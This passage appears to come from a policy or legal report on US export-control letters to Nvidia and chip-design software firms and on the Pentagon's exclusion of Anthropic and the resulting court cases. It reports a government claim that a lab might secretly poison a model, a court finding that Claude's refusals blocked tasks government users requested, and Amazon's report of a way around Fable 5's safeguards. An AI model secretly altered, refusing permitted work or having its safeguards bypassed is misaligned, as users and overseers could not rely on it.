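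*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more skeptical. It compares restrictions on weights to the failed American attempt to stop exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, when people copied the code, and warns that closing access would push use into places that are harder to monitor. The two views are compatible if the government only wants to reduce ordinary commercial use. In an emergency over a dangerous model, though, it might most need to stop hackers or a foreign military with their own servers. Sanctions would affect these users least, even if banks and hospitals stopped using the model within days.

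## The 2025 license letters to Nvidia and chip-design software firms

If the government wanted to stop a lab from publishing a model, it would probably send an is-informed letter, a private notice that imposes a license requirement on one company. In the spring of 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used these letters to stop the American chipmaker Nvidia and the three leading suppliers of chip-design software from making certain sales to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, and the software firms cut off Chinese customers. The government reversed both decisions within about three months, during trade talks with China. A year later, the Commerce Department sent the same type of letter to Anthropic.

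### A private notice about the H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023. Those rules mainly limited processing power, so Nvidia reduced the chip's processing power but kept the fast memory that makes a chip good at running trained AI models. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license.

According to an Nvidia filing quoted by TipRanks, the government told the company on April 9, 2025, that it now needed a license to sell certain chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two, so BIS had in effect written a new technical standard without publishing it.

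The government said it required licenses because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This matches section 744.23 of the EAR, which restricts exports for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking and lets BIS impose a license requirement by notifying individual companies. The concern had some basis. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a policy group that thought Tencent had very likely broken existing supercomputer limits by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model.

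On April 14, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so investors had traded its shares for most of a week without knowing about it. Nvidia filed under "Other Events", a heading for news that a company considers important but doesn't have to report under any other heading. A company without publicly traded securities would not normally have to file anything.

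Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading and that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the charge came to $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. It lost another $2.5 billion in H20 sales and expected to lose $8 billion more in the next quarter, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*.

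### The reversal and the 15% share

On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. BIS issued the first licenses in August, after the government had negotiated with Nvidia for a share of the revenue from these sales. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down to 15%. AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308 chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the arrangement could be a model for other industries.

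The government did not put these terms into a regulation. Nvidia wrote in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15%. The company also warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation.

Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under the licenses. Chinese regulators had questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so granting licenses was not enough to restart the business that BIS had stopped in a day. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its quarterly report. The government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

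### The terms for the stronger H200

In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the proceeds. BIS made the change in a published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. BIS had previously reviewed applications for such chips with a presumption of denial. It would now consider them case by case if the exporter met several conditions:

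- Shipments of the product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports could not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- The buyer had to screen remote users of the chips.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export.

The new policy covered only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. The government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

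BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 sales to China, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to reporting summarized by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. By May 2026, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not approved the imports, as MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

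Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive the week before, announced the halt on November 17 but did not explain it or say whether it was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports.

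### Whether the government may charge for a license

The main objection to the 15% share is that it violates the Constitution's Export Clause, which states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor tax on exports because the tax was based on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the port. The government may charge exporters for a service, but a percentage of sales bears little relation to the cost of processing a license.

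A second objection is that ECRA forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815).

The government's best reply is that Nvidia agreed to pay the 15% as part of a bargain it could have declined by not selling. The government could also read section 4815 narrowly, as a ban on application fees but not on a share of later sales, and point out that BIS often attaches conditions to licenses.

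The first reply is weak because Nvidia could not legally make the sales without a license, so it consented under pressure. The statutory argument is stronger, but license conditions normally reduce the risk that led BIS to require the license, and a payment to the Treasury does not help keep chips out of supercomputers.

The H200 tariff is easier to defend because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. It rests on a 1962 trade law, so the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against tariffs under IEEPA did not affect it. An opponent would argue that it is really an export tax, because Trump exempted chips imported for American data centers, which left the tariff mainly on chips passing through the United States to China.

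A court may never decide either question. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest injury, but suing would have put their licenses at risk. The same risk would discourage a frontier lab from challenging the terms of a license it badly needed. The government could also ask a lab for something other than money, such as early access to its models. The Export Clause restricts only taxes and duties, so the lab would need a different argument against that condition.

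### The letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and check the design for errors. Three suppliers dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a division of Germany's Siemens. BIS sent letters to all three in late May 2025.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) uses Cadence's public filing to describe the letter the company received. The letter required Cadence to get a license to supply design software and technology in two export categories, 3D991 and 3E991, if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user in any country. BIS normally controls these categories lightly and had not required a license for most Chinese customers.

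BIS based the requirement on an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. That test comes from section 744.21 of the EAR, which covers military end uses and, like section 744.23, lets BIS send individual notices. Kirkland & Ellis considered the letters a novel use of such notices. BIS had typically used them to restrict particular items going to particular recipients or destinations, but here it treated all of China as a diversion risk.

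On May 28, Synopsys reported its quarterly results and reaffirmed its forecast for the year. Its managers told investors they had heard nothing from BIS, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*. The letter arrived the next day, and Synopsys (2025) immediately suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year. About 12% of its revenue came from China. Its shares had already dropped on press reports of the restrictions, and they lost more than 10% over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Cadence's shares fell by a similar amount.

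Chinese engineers could keep using software already installed on their own computers, but the three suppliers could no longer send them updates or patches, so the software would have become less useful over time. A similar letter to a frontier lab could cut off most of its customers the same day, because they use a model on the lab's servers and have no copy of their own.

### Withdrawal as part of a trade deal

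When BIS sent the letters, American officials were complaining that China was slow to resume exports of rare earths, which it had restricted in April 2025. In June, negotiators in London agreed on a framework under which China would approve more of these exports and the United States would lift some of its own restrictions. On July 2, BIS told Synopsys that it had rescinded the company's letter, effective immediately (Synopsys 2025). The letter had been in force for 34 days. BIS also lifted the restrictions on Cadence and Siemens.

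The military risk was real. Later that month, Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting design software and hardware without a license. It admitted 61 violations of the EAR and faced $140 million in penalties, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS said Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List.

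But that risk had not disappeared in 34 days. BIS had also cited the risk of military use in China when it restricted American exports of ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics, and it lifted both restrictions on the same day. The best explanation is that BIS chose products China needed and gave a security reason that fit the regulations. Miller & Chevalier likewise found that the government was increasingly using export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

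### The published rule on remote access

BIS can act almost as quickly through a public rule, as it did with its November 2026 interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. It released the 132-page text on November 16, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, two months after companies had to start complying. It used its ECRA authority to skip prior notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

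The new section 744.24 requires a license for data centers that serve Chinese companies and exceed a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H200s. An operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work between linked data centers. The rule also covers a data center that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

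The table compares the three actions.

| | H20 notice | Design-software letters | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Nvidia; AMD faced a similar requirement | Three named suppliers | Everyone dealing in the covered chips |
| How the public learned | A securities filing six days later | Press reports and company statements | Publication by BIS |
| Time to adjust | None | None | 90 days for data centers already serving such customers; 30 days for some shipments on their way |
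| Comments | None | None | For 60 days after the rule took effect |
| Stated reason | Use in a Chinese supercomputer | Military use in China | Training and running advanced AI models for military or intelligence purposes |
| Outcome | Licenses from August 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025 | In force |

Publication lets companies read the same text as their competitors, find exceptions and point out mistakes. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online stores and social media companies. A letter binds only its recipient, so a rival with a similar product may be able to keep selling, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the bureau is treating companies consistently.

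Even so, the rule created some legal uncertainty about past remote access. Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, states that export controls had not previously barred data centers from giving Chinese customers remote access, but Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

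The rule also formally removed the January 2025 export category for AI model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

### Compliance first, bargaining afterward

None of the four companies publicly defied BIS or took it to court. They had no hearing to wait for, and violating an is-informed letter carries the same penalties as violating any other license requirement. In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the most the law allowed, over unlicensed exports.

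A company can apply for the license, but it cannot export the covered products while its application is pending, so applying may bring little relief in a crisis. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in 2025 and the first half of 2026 than before.

Bargaining was faster, but the companies had little control over it. China could offer rare earths in exchange for access to design software and chips, and Huang could lobby the president directly. A foreign government whose companies depended on an American lab's models might also bargain for access to them. The lab could not count on that, and it might have to accept terms unrelated to the reason for the letter.

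Easy reversal is also a weakness if the danger is real. Suppose BIS blocked foreign access to a model because the model could help people build weapons. A president could lift the restriction a month later in return for a trade concession, even if the model was just as dangerous and BIS still considered the risk unacceptable.

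## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, acted against Anthropic over the terms of its sales to the government. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a human decision. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the two exclusions in different courts, winning one case and losing the other.

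### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives an undisputed account of the early relationship. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited the two uses later in dispute.

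Those prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

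Hegseth had less room to compromise after January 9, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would probably have led other labs to ask for one. The argument also became public as Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and journalists began reporting on the negotiations.

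### The ultimatum and the February 27 posts

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

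The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would have required Hegseth to call Anthropic a danger to national security and the second would have required him to call it essential to national security. Lin later treated the second threat as evidence that Hegseth did not believe the grounds for the first.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In a Truth Social post the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

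Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and he directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

That last sentence was potentially the most dangerous for the company. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which are also military contractors. Its corporate disclosure named Amazon Web Services and Google as affiliates, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have made Amazon and Google choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which could have halted much of the lab's work. Exclusion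 from government contracts alone could not have done that. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

Civilian agencies quickly obeyed the president. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders the following week.

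### Two statutes and two courts

The formal findings came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the determinations on Tuesday. He used both section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 2010, and section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table compares the two sections.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
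|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
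| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require any beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to hear the case |

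Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials and explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Section 4713 gives the supplier more protection, but with a large exception. As the D.C. Circuit describes it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth used this exception. Anthropic (2026) stated in its opening brief that it received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination until March 19.

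Congress gave companies 60 days to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit and barred every other court from reviewing it. A section 3252 designation could be challenged in an ordinary federal court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, challenging the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit and the designation, along with the two posts, in federal court in San Francisco. Using both statutes helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic had to win both cases before it could work on Pentagon contracts again.

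### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), she described the underlying dispute as being about whether the Pentagon or a private company decides what an AI tool can safely do, but she did not try to settle it. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

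The Pentagon's explanation of the danger then changed. In his March 2 memo and March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. By summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lawfare summarized the government's position at the July hearing as distrust of Anthropic and fear that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians.

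On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin inferred the motive from the officials' statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to accept the clause would have led to the same result even without its public statements. Lin rejected this partly because the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.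 Officials first raised the possibility of a supply-chain designation after the dispute became public.

The government normally has more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than as a regulator. Lin held that the more lenient test for customers did not apply because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would have lost under either test.

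The due-process claim depended on whether Anthropic had lost anything the Fifth Amendment protects. Damage to a reputation counts only if the government also takes away a legal right, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin found that the government therefore owed it a warning and a chance to reply unless there was a genuine emergency. She saw none, since the Pentagon controlled whether and when it deployed any new version of Claude. Secrecy had not prevented a warning either, because the government later filed its whole record publicly. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how its models work.

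She also found that the designation violated section 3252, which she read as covering hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had not discussed any less intrusive measure in its letters to Congress. Its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Its supporting documents all dated from after Hegseth's post, except for a contractor's report of February 26, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

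Lin canceled the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and she barred agencies from carrying out the president's order. Anthropic lost one claim outright because it had not shown that the president clearly lacked the constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using a product.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings for the Pentagon

On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion during the lawsuit in the section 4713 case. In an unsigned statement attached to the order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and decided the motion by comparing the possible harms, without answering those questions. They found that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, but that these were "primarily financial", while a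 stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a significant conflict.

As a result, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still serve other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported. This split remains in place. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness".

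At the May 19 hearing, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whitford reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026) that Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

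More than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government. It argued that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

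Katsas took a similarly broad view of the risk when he and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. He found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

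The majority rejected both constitutional claims. On due process, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. The Pentagon reconsidered its determination, and Anthropic told the court on June 4 that it had received the decision. On the First Amendment, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

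Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. She evidently thought Anthropic's conduct fell outside that definition. In a related criticism, Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

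### Where the two courts disagree

The rulings conflict partly because the statutes are worded differently. A supplier that openly builds refusals into its product is hardly an "adversary" who subverts a military system, but it might be a "person" who manipulates how the product works. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority could therefore both be right about their own statutes. Lin also reviewed the posts, the government-wide ban and the boycott, while the appeals judges considered only an exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks much more like a customer's choice of supplier.

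But they also gave conflicting accounts of the same events.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Had Claude's restrictions interfered with government work? | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) met some refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem | The restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks that government users requested |
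| Had Anthropic cast doubt on a military operation? | One executive questioned a use of Claude in a remark to a software vendor, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection | A dispute over the contract left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | It learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing | It received prompt notice with reasons, then a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion |
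| Why did Hegseth exclude it? | To make an example of a company that had criticized the government | Because it refused an essential contract term |

Lin gives more detail on what Anthropic can do to a model. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before deploying it. The government said it had begun auditing the Anthropic software it already had, but it did not claim to have found tampering.

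The majority's best point is that testing cannot rule out every unexpected refusal, because Anthropic trains values into its models and nobody can fully predict how a model will apply them. But that is a reason for caution about any lab's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only difference left was Anthropic's trustworthiness.

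The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to other frontier labs, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If such training can count as manipulating a product, a defense secretary could exclude almost any lab whose contract terms he disliked. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns of this uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

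The due-process rulings are the hardest to reconcile. Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit itself had decided on August 18. The court held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labeling it a Chinese military company, because officials had shown no particular need for haste. It would be odd if an American lab were entitled to less warning than Hesai. The government answers that section 4713 expressly allows it to delay notice in urgent cases. It is doubtful that Anthropic's case was urgent, since Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude.

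### The appeals in late 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

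The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally set aside the September judgment while they reconsider. If they refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

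In the California case, the Ninth Circuit granted the government's request to pause the appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit case was resolved, and gave the government 21 days after that to propose a next step. The appeal was still open in October, but it now has little practical importance because Lin's final judgment has replaced the injunction. The government must overturn that judgment to restore the section 3252 designation.

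The Ninth Circuit might be more sympathetic to the government than Lin was. In a 2026 case brought by federal employees' unions, it upheld a presidential order despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points, because it found that the president would have issued the order anyway. Lin distinguished that case because the attacks on Anthropic were in the orders themselves.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and subcontracts under section 4713. Other agencies cannot refuse to deal with the company because of Trump's post, though they can choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

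### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days, by September 1. He also told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. The D.C. Circuit judges wrote in April that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude. But the government's lawyers argued in California that summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, so the extent of the direct losses is unclear.

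The effect on other customers is somewhat better documented. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Several law firms advised defense contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

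In sworn evidence, Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These were projections that assumed the government would enforce the restrictions in full, and Lin's injunction prevented the wider measures from being tested.

Some evidence suggests that the dispute also helped Anthropic. Amodei told employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Anthropic's app had reached second place in the App Store. He said publicly on March 5 that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The government cited the company's revenue growth between April and June as proof that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction, but it suggests that losing the Pentagon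 alone did not seriously threaten the business.

### The government's continued interest in Claude

Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic while they excluded it. On March 2, Michael called the company an unacceptable threat to national security in his memo. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed.

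A month later, on April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so the exclusion apparently did not keep Anthropic's newest model out of the department entirely.

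This could have an innocent explanation. Testing a company's software for defensive purposes is less risky than relying on it in combat, and a government may want to study the most capable models even if it distrusts the company that makes them. But the government offered Lin no evidence for this or any other explanation.

### Whether the pressure changed Anthropic's terms

Anthropic made its largest concessions before Hegseth threatened it, agreeing during the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions, apparently to keep an important customer. Neither court recorded any further concession after the ultimatum. Anthropic let the deadline pass, lost its place in Pentagon contracts, and continued through the fall to fight the exclusion and defend its refusal to permit the two uses.

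The pressure failed partly because Hegseth threatened to take away military business that Anthropic could do without. The ban on commercial dealings might have worked, since Anthropic could not have trained or run its models for long without its cloud suppliers. But the ban had no legal basis, and Lin blocked it within a month. Public attention also made it harder for Anthropic to give in. A lab that depended more on military revenue, or that could settle quietly, might have accepted the clause.

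Hegseth had more success getting the terms he wanted from other companies. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Other labs saw what could happen to a company that refused. In addition, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

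Exclusion is therefore a poor way to redirect a particular lab's work. The government can buy from other labs, which is enough when their models are about as good, but it gains no control over the excluded lab's research and no access to a model that only that lab has. By April the government wanted Mythos and had to ask Anthropic for it. Of Hegseth's two threats, only the one to use the Defense Production Act was aimed at making the company serve the military on his terms, and he did not carry it out.

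## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

Anthropic lost one customer when the Pentagon excluded it, but most of its business continued. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice it had sent to chip firms a year earlier. The letter required a license before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that evening, and the public version stayed offline for 18 days. The letter relied on a theory of export law that BIS had never used, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

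### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

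A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before its launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

But relations were already poor, and not only because of the Pentagon dispute. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe a disagreement over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut that company off soon after the government asked it to. Even before Fable's launch, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

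Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

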